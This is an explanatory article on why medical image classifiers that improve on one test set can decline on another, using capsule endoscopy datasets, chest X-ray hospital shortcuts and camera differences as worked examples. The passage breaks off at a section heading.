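# Why a medical image classifier that gains on one test set can lose on another

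## What it means to gain on one test set and lose on another

A medical image classifier is a computer program that assigns a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, to one of a fixed set of classes. The classes may be just diseased and healthy, or a dozen kinds of finding. Developers collect thousands of images that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. They then score the program on images that were not used to train it.

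Much research on medical image classifiers tries to raise their test scores through training changes, such as adding data, using a different mix of images, choosing another network design, or penalising errors in a new way. A training change that raises the score on one hospital's images can lower it on another's.

In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) trained a Swin neural network to recognise findings such as ulcers and bleeding in images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera that films the gut. They trained one version on the original images and another on images with random flips and rotations. On test images from a hospital in Delhi, the flips and rotations raised the network's macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages over the kinds of finding, from 0.190 to 0.280. On test images from Germany, they lowered it from 0.290 to 0.278. A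 developer's decision to keep the flips and rotations would therefore have depended on which of the two test sets they had.

### Training, tuning and testing

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Swin-B, the network in this case, has about 87 million of them. It takes in an image's pixel values and outputs a score for each class. During training, a formula called the loss measures the mismatch between those scores and the doctor's label as a single number, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that number. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

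Hanson and Jha started with networks pretrained on large collections of general, non-medical images. For the Swin network, they kept the pretrained weights frozen for five epochs while a new final layer learned the capsule classes, then let the whole network adjust. They also showed it images of rare classes more often than random sampling would have. Both versions were trained this way and differed only in augmentation, the random distortion of training images. With augmentation, each image had separate 50% chances of a left-right flip, a top-bottom flip and a rotation of up to 15 degrees. This is reasonable because a capsule tumbles as it travels, so its images have no fixed "up", and flipping or rotating an image of an ulcer doesn't change the diagnosis.

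Developers tune a classifier by using images separate from the training set to choose how many epochs to run and which of several networks to keep. They should use the test images only after tuning, and those images should not have influenced the weights or these choices.

The word "validation" is ambiguous because machine-learning engineers often use it for tuning, while medical statisticians use it for the final test. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages the word and recommends "internal testing" and "external testing" instead. An internal test uses images held out from the source dataset, which also supplied the training images. An external test uses images from a hospital or dataset that played no part in training. An internal test can show that the classifier has done more than memorise its training images.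 But the held-out images usually come from the same cameras and labelling team, so a good internal score doesn't show how well the classifier will work on images from elsewhere.

### Capsule endoscopy and three datasets

Doctors use capsule endoscopy mainly to look at the small bowel, which is hard to reach with an ordinary endoscope. The capsule holds a camera, lights and a battery. It drifts through the gut without steering and sends its pictures to a recorder. Smedsrud, Thambawita and colleagues (2021) report in *Kvasir-Capsule, a video capsule endoscopy dataset* that one examination produces 50,000 to 100,000 frames. Handa, Mahbod and colleagues (2024) report in *Capsule Vision 2024 Challenge* that an experienced specialist needs two to three hours to review them. Most frames show healthy bowel or nothing useful, so a program that could pick out the others would be valuable.

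Smedsrud and colleagues' Kvasir-Capsule dataset comes from Bærum Hospital in Norway. It holds 117 videos from 2016 to 2018, all from one capsule model, the Olympus Endocapsule 10. Three master's students labelled frames from 43 of the videos and two expert readers checked the labels, giving 47,238 labelled frames in 14 classes. About 73% of the labelled frames show normal, clean bowel lining.

Capsule Vision 2024, or CV2024, began as a competition. Its organisers assembled most of the training data from existing collections: of 37,607 training frames, 27,011 come from Kvasir-Capsule and 9,996 from SEE-AI, a Japanese dataset. The test set has 4,385 frames from more than 70 patient videos at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi. Of these, 3,526 are normal and 17 show erythema, a reddening of the bowel lining. The test is much closer to external than internal, but it is not fully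 external because the organisers also put 224 Delhi frames of ulcers and worms, 0.6% of the training data, into the training set.

*Galar* (Le Floch, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes 80 videos with 3,513,539 annotated frames from a university hospital in Dresden, Germany, and an outpatient practice in nearby Dippoldiswalde. The recordings date from 2011 to 2023 and come from Olympus and PillCam capsules. The team picked the 80 from 449 recordings and took only videos that showed disease. Hanson and Jha did not train their networks on any Galar images, so Galar is a strictly external test of those networks.

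The three datasets use different lists of classes, so Hanson and Jha tested every network on the eight that all three share: normal, ulcer, erosion, erythema, bleeding, foreign body, angioectasia (small widened blood vessels) and lymphangiectasia (widened lymph vessels). They discarded a network's scores for any other class, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and took the class with the highest score as the answer. They drew at most 500 frames per class from Galar, 3,560 in all, with only 60 of foreign bodies. The two test sets differ greatly in class balance, the share of each class in a dataset, with normal frames making up 81% of the Delhi images used in the comparison and 14% of the Galar ones.

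### What the scores measure

The example for all the measures comes from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Its model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women the model was run on, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the prevalence (the share with the disease) was 49%.

To turn a probability into a decision, doctors need a threshold, the score above which a case is classified as diseased. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and correctly left 296 unflagged. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases classified correctly, was therefore 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity, the share of healthy cases classified correctly, was 296 of 460, or 64%. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers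 sensitivity. Here it would have spared some women with benign tumours a needless major operation but missed more cancers.

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. It was 0.91 in this example, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if all the model's probabilities were divided by 100, no woman would reach the threshold and every cancer would go unflagged, but the AUC would not change.

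F1 depends on the decisions. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are diseased (414 of 578, or 72%), in a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × 414 / (2 × 414 + 164 + 20) = 0.82

If benign tumours are the class to find, the same decisions give an F1 of 0.76. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.79. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the predicted and true classes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it is a little over 0.6.

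With eight classes, the classifier picks the class with the highest score instead of applying a single threshold. Macro F1 averages the eight classes' F1 scores, and the mean AUC averages eight comparisons of one class against the rest. Because macro F1 weights the classes equally, the 17 erythema frames from Delhi count for as much as the 3,526 normal ones. A classifier that used to miss all 17 and now finds eight of them, with eight false alarms, gains about 0.06 in macro F1 from that class alone. Van Calster and colleagues warn against using F1 for medical models altogether, partly because it ignores the healthy cases a model correctly leaves alone.

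### The flips and rotations again

With these measures in hand, the opening case looks less simple.

| | Delhi, without flips and rotations | Delhi, with | Galar, without | Galar, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.190 | 0.280 | 0.290 | 0.278 |
| MCC | 0.025 | 0.252 | 0.231 | 0.208 |
| Mean AUC | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.733 |

MCC moved in the same directions as macro F1, so the reversal is not specific to one metric. Mean AUC rose on both test sets, but only slightly. Flips and rotations made almost no difference to how well the network ranks ulcers above non-ulcers, or bleeding above everything else, but they did change which class scored highest. Without them, the Delhi MCC was 0.025, barely better than chance, but the AUC was 0.745, so the scores carried a good deal of information that the final answers did not use.

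Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. The gain in Delhi is 0.090 and the loss on Galar is only 0.012, so the loss is less certain. These two versions are the only pair in Hanson and Jha's CV2024 experiments that differ in nothing but flips and rotations, and Hanson and Jha decline to credit any single part of the training with a causal effect.

The same experiments also show reversals in the other direction. Hanson and Jha trained a different network, CAFormer, with three kinds of random colour change. Each lowered macro F1 in Delhi and raised it on Galar, compared with the same network without them. The clearest reversal came from distorting each colour channel separately, which lowered the Delhi score from 0.227 to 0.206 and raised the Galar score from 0.290 to 0.313. The two test sets therefore differ in more than difficulty.

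A reversal, in which a change to a classifier helps on one test set and hurts on another, is different from a drop in score between the two sets. Classifiers nearly always score lower on images from a new source. Regmi and Jha (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, trained 19 networks on Kvasir-Capsule, three times each, and every one had a lower MCC on the Delhi images than on Kvasir-Capsule's own test frames. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which scored highest on the Delhi images, went from 0.396 to 0.207, though the comparison is rough because the networks chose among eleven classes on Kvasir-Capsule and eight on the Delhi images. A training change that added 0.05 to both scores would help on both test sets and leave the drop just as large. In the flips-and-rotations case, we need to explain why the comparison between two versions of the same network came out differently on the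 two test sets.

### A model that transfers and a recipe that transfers

The claim that flips and rotations improve capsule classifiers can mean two things. It may mean that a particular trained network, with its weights fixed, will do better on another hospital's images than one trained the same way but without flips and rotations. Or it may mean that people who train a network on their own images will get better results if they include flips and rotations.

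Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, made the same distinction between a classifier, which assigns an example to a class, and a learning algorithm, which constructs a classifier from labelled examples. A company that sells an instrument that classifies blood cells ships one finished classifier and wants the best one it can find, while a company that sells an email program that learns each user's idea of junk mail ships the algorithm. Dietterich called whether one algorithm will beat another on examples from new domains "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning".

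In two studies of hospital data, a training method transferred to new hospitals better than a trained model did. *Prediction across healthcare settings* compared the two on predicting which emergency department patients would need admission. A ready-made model from one site had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for models trained on each site's own data. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, performance fell when a trained model moved to another hospital, while one common design, retrained on each hospital's data, worked in live use at three hospitals. Neither study used images, and admission depends on local habits, such as which blood tests the staff order, so the gap may well be narrower for image classifiers.

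The flips-and-rotations case is relevant only to the claim about models. Hanson and Jha trained both versions on the CV2024 data and tested them on two test sets. To test the recipe, they would have had to train with and without flips and rotations on Kvasir-Capsule, Galar and other collections, and see how often they helped. Their paper is about how the ranking of whole networks changes from one dataset to another. A hospital in Dresden that planned to train its own classifier would learn very little from the loss of 0.012 on Galar about whether to flip its training images.

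### Five explanations

A training change could help in Delhi and hurt in Germany for several reasons. The classifier may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source dataset but is not a sign of the disease, and the change may have made it rely on that shortcut more or less. The equipment may differ (acquisition shift), so that a change suited to one camera's images does not suit another's. The class balance may differ (prevalence shift), in which case a change that makes the classifier predict "normal" more often raises the score where most images are normal and lowers it where few are. The patients may differ, or the people who labelled the images may have distinguished erosions from ulcers differently (annotation shift). The gain may also be unproven because it came from one lucky training run, from overlap between training and test images (leakage), or from picking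 the best of many attempts.

These explanations can all be true at once. Hanson and Jha allow that differences in acquisition and labelling may both contribute to the changes between capsule datasets. Their two test sets also differ in class balance, and a single training run adds noise.

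## First explanation: the classifier has learned to recognise the hospital

Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two hospitals. One mostly X-rays seriously ill inpatients and the other mostly outpatients, so pneumonia is far more common in the first hospital's images. Anything that marks an image as coming from the first hospital, such as the lettering on a label or the brightness of the background, now predicts pneumonia. Training does not distinguish these marks from the cloudy patches a radiologist looks for, and it strengthens the weights that respond to them because doing so reduces the loss. Held-out images from the same two hospitals carry the same marks, so relying on them also improves the internal test score. At a third hospital, the marks are absent or appear with different patients, so relying on them stops helping or causes errors.

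If this explanation is right, a training change can raise the internal score just by making the classifier better at recognising which hospital an image came from. Adding more images from a hospital where many patients are sick could have this effect, as could using a network large enough to detect fainter marks that identify the hospital.

A classifier can greatly reduce its loss by recognising which hospital an image came from. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer, averaged over the images. It is zero when the classifier is certain and correct, and it grows as that probability falls. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected X-rays from two American hospital systems where pneumonia appeared in 34.2% and 1.2%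 of the images, or 10.3% of the two sets together. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 10.3% has an average loss of 0.33. A classifier that recognises the hospital and gives each image that hospital's rate has an average loss of 0.22, about a third lower, without having learned anything about pneumonia.

Kina and Petersen (2026) generalise this in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. Ordinary training fits a classifier's probabilities to the disease prevalence in each group of images the classifier can distinguish. If prevalence differs between two groups only because of how the dataset was assembled, the classifier becomes overconfident about disease in the higher-prevalence group and underconfident in the other.

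### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Most later work on hospital shortcuts in X-rays goes back to a study by Zech and colleagues. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the 112,120 images from the NIH Clinical Center (the US government's research hospital), 34.2% of the 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The team's labelling program also counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as showing pneumonia when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

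They trained a DenseNet-121, a network with about seven million weights that developers had pretrained on everyday photographs, to recognise nine findings including pneumonia. One version learned from NIH images, another from Mount Sinai images, and a third from both. They kept each patient's images in a single set, so no patient appeared in both training and test data, and they reserved every Indiana image for external testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

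| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network scored 0.931 on its internal test and 0.815 in Indiana. But on Mount Sinai's images it was barely better than the network trained only there (0.805 against 0.802), and on the NIH's images it was slightly worse than the network trained only on those (0.733 against 0.750). Pooling had not made it noticeably better at picking out the pneumonia patients within either hospital, and it reached its high score only when the test mixed the two hospitals' images.

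To test whether an X-ray shows where it was taken, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. Covering the token would not have been enough, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average.

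### Why the hospital alone gives a high AUC

After a reviewer's comment, the team tested a classifier that ignored the image and ranked each patient by how common the disease was at their hospital. Its AUC of 0.861 on the joint test set was higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital, because patients with the disease came mostly from hospitals where it was more common.

The AUC compares pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, and a tie counts as half. Let *a* be the share of diseased images that come from the high-prevalence hospital and *b* the share of healthy images that come from it. The hospital-only classifier gives every image one of two scores. It ranks a pair correctly when the diseased image comes from the high-prevalence hospital and the healthy one does not, which has probability *a*(1 − *b*). It ties when both come from the same hospital, which has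 probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Adding the first to half of the second gives

AUC = ½ (1 + *a* − *b*)

Of the 15,868 pneumonia images from the two hospitals, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, so *a* is 91.5%. Of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, so *b* is 20.1%. The formula gives 0.857. The published 0.861 is for the held-out test images, whose mix differs slightly.

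The same shares explain the pooled network's 0.931. About 73% of possible pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. Only about a quarter compare two patients from the same hospital, and the network ranked 73% to 81% of those correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked almost all the cross-hospital pairs correctly.

Part of that success may be legitimate, however. The network trained only on Mount Sinai's images couldn't have learned that NIH images are usually healthy, yet it still reached 0.862 on the joint test set. Lung consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, appeared in 60% of Mount Sinai's images and 4% of the NIH's. A network that responds to diseased lungs would therefore rank most of Mount Sinai's patients above most of the NIH's without recognising the hospital. The rise from 0.862 to 0.931 is a better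 measure of what pooling added than the rise from 0.5 to 0.931.

The arithmetic applies to any dataset that combines places with different patients. In *Multimodal Knowledge Aggregation for Microbial Keratitis*, Wang, Woodward and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell bacterial from fungal infections of the cornea, using eye photographs and a few clinical details from 1,645 patients in India and the United States. In the Indian group 82% of infections were fungal, and in the American group 82% were bacterial. Country alone gives an AUC of 0.782, both by the formula and in their own calculation. The network scored 0.899 on both countries together, 0.839 within India and 0.670 within the United States. Its overall accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 81.9% for simply calling every American infection bacterial and every Indian one fungal. It missed about 70% of the American fungal infections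 and 61% of the Indian bacterial ones, which are the cases where a doctor relying on local experience would most need help.

A classifier sometimes predicts a diagnosis less well than the name of the site alone would. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, studied walking measurements from 133 people, recorded on a pressure-sensitive walkway at three sites. One site had contributed only people with Parkinson's disease and another only people without it. A classifier given 159 walking measurements had an AUC of 0.882, while one given only the site had an AUC of 0.955. At the one site with both kinds of participant, the walking measurements gave an AUC of 0.668, with a 95% confidence interval (the range that sampling noise leaves plausible) from 0.477 to 0.836. No participant was in both the training and test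 data in any of these comparisons, but this separation does not remove a link between site and diagnosis that is present in both sets.

### Changing only the prevalence

The NIH and Mount Sinai differ in many ways besides prevalence, so none of this yet shows that a prevalence difference causes a classifier to do badly elsewhere. Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts from the two hospitals, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out images from both hospitals and on the Indiana images. The second column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each cohort.

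| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The experiment produced this reversal deliberately by changing the choice of training images. A developer with only the internal test would have picked the network with an internal AUC of 0.899, which scored lowest of the five in Indiana.

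The internal gain is clear, but the external loss is less certain because the Indiana set contains only 39 images with pneumonia. On that set, the confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unbalanced one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The significance tests compared each network's internal score with its Indiana score and did not compare the networks' Indiana scores with each other. However, all four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one in Indiana, and the more extreme cohort did worse in each direction of imbalance, a pattern that is unlikely to arise by chance.

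### COVID-19 and the extreme case

In 2020 many research groups reported that their classifiers detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. They usually took the COVID-19 images from one collection and the images of other patients from another. In the formula, *a* is then 100% and *b* is zero, so a classifier that recognises only the source gets an AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a classifier that detects COVID-19 in X-rays. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from the figures of scientific papers and other websites, with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. Their second took X-rays with and without COVID-19 from the region of Valencia in Spain, although from separate collections. Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the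 second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on X-rays from that dataset and badly on the first, so drawing both groups of patients from one region didn't remove the problem.

The researchers then altered individual X-rays to see what the networks relied on. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell to less than a two-hundredth of their original value for the patient with it. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the frame, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds sharply. These edits test reliance directly, because the network's output changed while the lungs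 in the image stayed the same.

The team also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have had less capacity to learn shortcuts, did no better on the other dataset. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some COVID-19 patients there may have had normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

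Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to remove the obvious clues to each image's source before training. They preferred raw image files to published figures, left out children's X-rays and cropped each image to the lungs, which removed most of the lettering in the corners. They then trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. When the COVID-19 training images came from Germany and the other pneumonia images from the NIH, the network scored an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. When both sets of training images came from the Valencia region, it scored 0.96 on new images from that region and 0.63 on images from elsewhere.

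An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the network had learned features that pointed to the wrong diagnosis in the new images, rather than merely lacking useful information. If, for example, a darker background goes with COVID-19 in the training data and with ordinary pneumonia elsewhere, a network that relies on the background will rank the new patients in reverse. A classifier that has learned such a shortcut can therefore do worse on new images than one that has learned less.

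Whether these datasets contain shortcuts seems to depend more on how people assembled them than on the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate the two classes. It reports that both properties work as shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, and that neither does in three collections that medical professionals curated. One of the three, BIMCV from the Valencia region, also supplied the COVID-19 images in the Spanish data above, but DeGrave and colleagues and Ben Ahmed and colleagues both took their comparison patients from a different collection, PadChest.

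### Estimating the shortcut without a second hospital

Developers often have no external images. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate the external score from the source dataset alone. They randomly rearrange the pixels within every image, so that an X-ray becomes grey noise in which no doctor could see a heart or a lung. The only information left is how many pixels there are of each brightness. They then train a fresh network on the rearranged images. If it still beats guessing, brightness alone predicts the label, and they take the excess over 0.5 as the part of the original score that came from shortcuts:

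estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC after shuffling + 0.5

The study covered 13 datasets from 207,487 patients and included CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and hospital discharge letters as well as X-rays. For text, the researchers shuffled words and letters. Some of the results were:

| Training data | Internal AUC | AUC after shuffling | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
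| Chest X-rays, Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low, but the errors varied a good deal. For the Stanford X-rays, the uncorrected internal AUC was closer to the truth than the estimate was, and for the heart recordings, the estimate was 0.18 too low.

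The method assumes that any signal left after shuffling won't work at other hospitals. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this by testing the networks trained on shuffled data on shuffled data from other hospitals, where the average AUC was 0.52. The brightness patterns therefore predicted disease at the original hospital but hardly at all elsewhere, which strongly supports the shortcut explanation across several kinds of data. The estimate can still err in both directions. Real signs of disease can alter brightness, and the method would wrongly subtract them. It would also miss a shortcut that depends on shape or position and leaves the overall brightness unchanged.

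A network trained on noise can use only brightness, so its success shows that the shortcut was available, but a network trained on intact images might rely on the anatomy instead, particularly when the disease is easy to see.

### Recognising the hospital and using it

Much of the evidence shows that a network can recognise the hospital when trained only to do that, which doesn't establish that a disease classifier does the same. A mark can also be easy to recognise but little help in predicting disease. In Zech and colleagues' data, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, partly because the two used different manufacturers' machines. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but 93% of the images came from there, so a classifier that knew only the department would have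 an AUC of just 0.51 for pneumonia.

Their external results were also less uniform than the pooled network's drop suggests. Of five comparisons between an internal test and a test at another hospital, three showed a significant fall. The other two were the single-hospital networks tested on Indiana images, which went from 0.750 to 0.725 and from 0.802 to 0.756. With 39 pneumonia images, a test could easily miss a fall of that size, so these results show that a fall isn't always large, but not that the networks performed equally well there. A network trained at one hospital also can't have learned a difference between hospitals, so the Mount Sinai network's drop to 0.717 on NIH images must have had another cause, such as a shortcut within Mount Sinai or a real difference in patients, labels or equipment.

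Researchers sometimes look for shortcuts inside a disease classifier rather than training a separate network. They freeze everything except the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into an answer, and retrain that layer to predict something other than the disease. If the retrained layer succeeds, the features contain that information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained to find disease in X-rays, eye photographs and skin images all carried information about patients' age, sex and race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why this test can't show whether the classifier uses the information. For example, a classifier might separate blue shapes from orange ones with one weighting of two features, while a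 different weighting of the same features would separate crosses from circles. The features then contain information about shape, but shape has no influence on the classifier's answers. Similarly, a diagnosis depends on how the original last layer weights the features, and the test replaces that layer.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, showed the difference using patient age in place of the hospital. They trained networks to find fluid around the lungs and adjusted how strongly each network's features encoded age. They trained some networks on data in which patients with and without fluid were of similar ages, and others on data in which the two groups differed by 11 years. Among networks that encoded age equally well, error rates varied by about 1.6% per decade of patient age after the balanced training and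 by about 47% after the unbalanced training. How strongly a network encoded age was therefore a poor guide to how much age affected its errors. That effect depended on the link between age and disease in the training data, just as the split of pneumonia cases mattered in the five artificial cohorts.

The same caution applies to foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on huge image collections and then adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares several that process microscope images of tissue and reports that the medical centre substantially influences all of them. But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Zhang that removed much of the hospital information from one such network's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital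 dropped from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell from 0.982 to 0.961, so the diagnosis there hardly depended on the hospital information. The small loss for the disease is itself ambiguous, because hospital marks can overlap with real differences in how severe the disease was or how the laboratory prepared the tissue.

But networks do use a mark when it is strongly associated with a disease in training. Kina and Petersen studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. They selected training images so that a drain appeared in 75% of those with pneumothorax and 25% of those without it. A standard network then had an AUC of 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.23 on images that broke it, such as an untreated pneumothorax. Their correction adjusts the network's scores separately for images with and without a drain,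 as if pneumothorax had been equally common in both groups. This brought both AUCs to 0.73, which shows that the network had learned something about collapsed lungs but that its reliance on the drain had hidden this. The test sets had only 100 images each, but the results are averages over ten training runs.

Applying the correction requires knowing whether each new image contains a drain, and few hospital marks are as easy to identify. Wang and colleagues, for instance, could not establish that their cornea network used geography. It remained weaker on the infection that was rarer in each country even after they removed the country from its inputs, as expected if the photographs reveal the country. But the weakness also persisted when they trained separate networks within each country, which had no differences between countries to learn. They note that the mix of cases, referral patterns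 and the small number of American fungal infections could also explain the result.

An external test can also miss a shortcut if the shortcut works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If hospitals everywhere X-ray sicker patients in bed, the direction of the beam predicts illness everywhere. A training change that made the classifier rely more on beam direction would then raise its score at both hospitals, and no reversal would reveal the shortcut.

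### A possible shortcut in the capsule images

The capsule networks from the opening example fit the usual explanation imperfectly, because Delhi supplied only 224 of their training frames. But all 224 showed ulcers or worms, so any mark of the Delhi camera predicted disease perfectly during training, but most of the Delhi test frames were normal.

A network that had learned this link would tend to label normal frames from Delhi as ulcers. The bias would affect all the Delhi frames, so it could make many of the final answers wrong while barely changing how the frames were ranked. The network trained without flips and rotations showed this pattern in Delhi, where its final answers were little better than chance although its AUC was not. But learning the wrong class balance could equally have produced this pattern. It's also unclear why flips and rotations would weaken the link, since they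 disrupt marks that depend on position, such as lettering in a corner, but leave colour and sharpness much as they were. Retraining both versions without the 224 frames would test the explanation. If the shortcut was responsible, the version without flips and rotations should close most of the gap in Delhi.

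## Second explanation: cameras, scanners and image processing differ

Suppose a hospital films every patient with the same model of capsule camera, and a network trained on its images learns to recognise inflamed bowel by colour. In these images, a pixel's red value is typically 1.5 times its green value in healthy lining and 1.9 times in inflamed lining, so the network learns a boundary near 1.7. A second hospital uses a capsule with a warmer light, which adds 0.5 to both ratios. The ratio in healthy lining is now 2.0, so the network classifies all of it as inflamed.

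This is acquisition shift, in which the network has learned a real sign of disease, but the sign looks different in images from the new equipment. Unlike a shortcut, it can occur even when the equipment and the disease are unrelated in the source dataset. Every patient at the first hospital, sick or healthy, swallowed the same model of capsule, so the camera could not predict the diagnosis. Matching disease prevalence between the hospitals would not help here.

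A training change that makes the network rely more on the exact shade of red would raise its score at the first hospital and lower it at the second. A change that makes it rely more on texture or shape might do the reverse.

In this example, inflamed lining at the second hospital measures 2.4, still above the healthy 2.0, so the AUC there stays the same, but specificity at the old threshold falls sharply. If a test set mixes images from the two cameras, the AUC falls too, because healthy lining from the second hospital (2.0) ranks above inflamed lining from the first (1.9).

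### What happens between the bowel wall and the pixels

Images from different endoscopes differ most visibly in colour. *Cross-Dataset Harmonization for Robust Endoscopic Image Analysis* (Imtiaz and Iakovidis, 2026) attributes this to the image sensor and the light source. Blood looks red because haemoglobin absorbs green and blue light, but the balance of red and green in a pixel also depends on the lamp and the sensor. A capsule endoscope's light is also uneven. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes it as brightest in the middle of the frame and fading towards the edges, so the same patch of bowel is darker near the edge.

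Software then alters what the sensor recorded. Sharpening, for example, exaggerates the difference between a pixel and its neighbours, so a value of 120 among neighbours averaging 100 might become 130. This makes small vessels and lesion edges stand out and changes the fine patterns that a network's early layers respond to.

Resolution also varies. In Galar, Olympus frames measure 336 by 336 pixels and PillCam frames up to 576 by 576. A network takes images of one fixed size, so if its input is 384 pixels wide, the Olympus frames are enlarged and the PillCam frames shrunk, and the same vessel may look soft in one and crisp in the other. Lossy video compression also discards fine detail to save space. The Olympus system behind Kvasir-Capsule stores its video in H.264, while Le Floch and colleagues converted Galar's recordings from the makers' own formats to MPEG.

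### Which capsule filmed Kvasir-Capsule?

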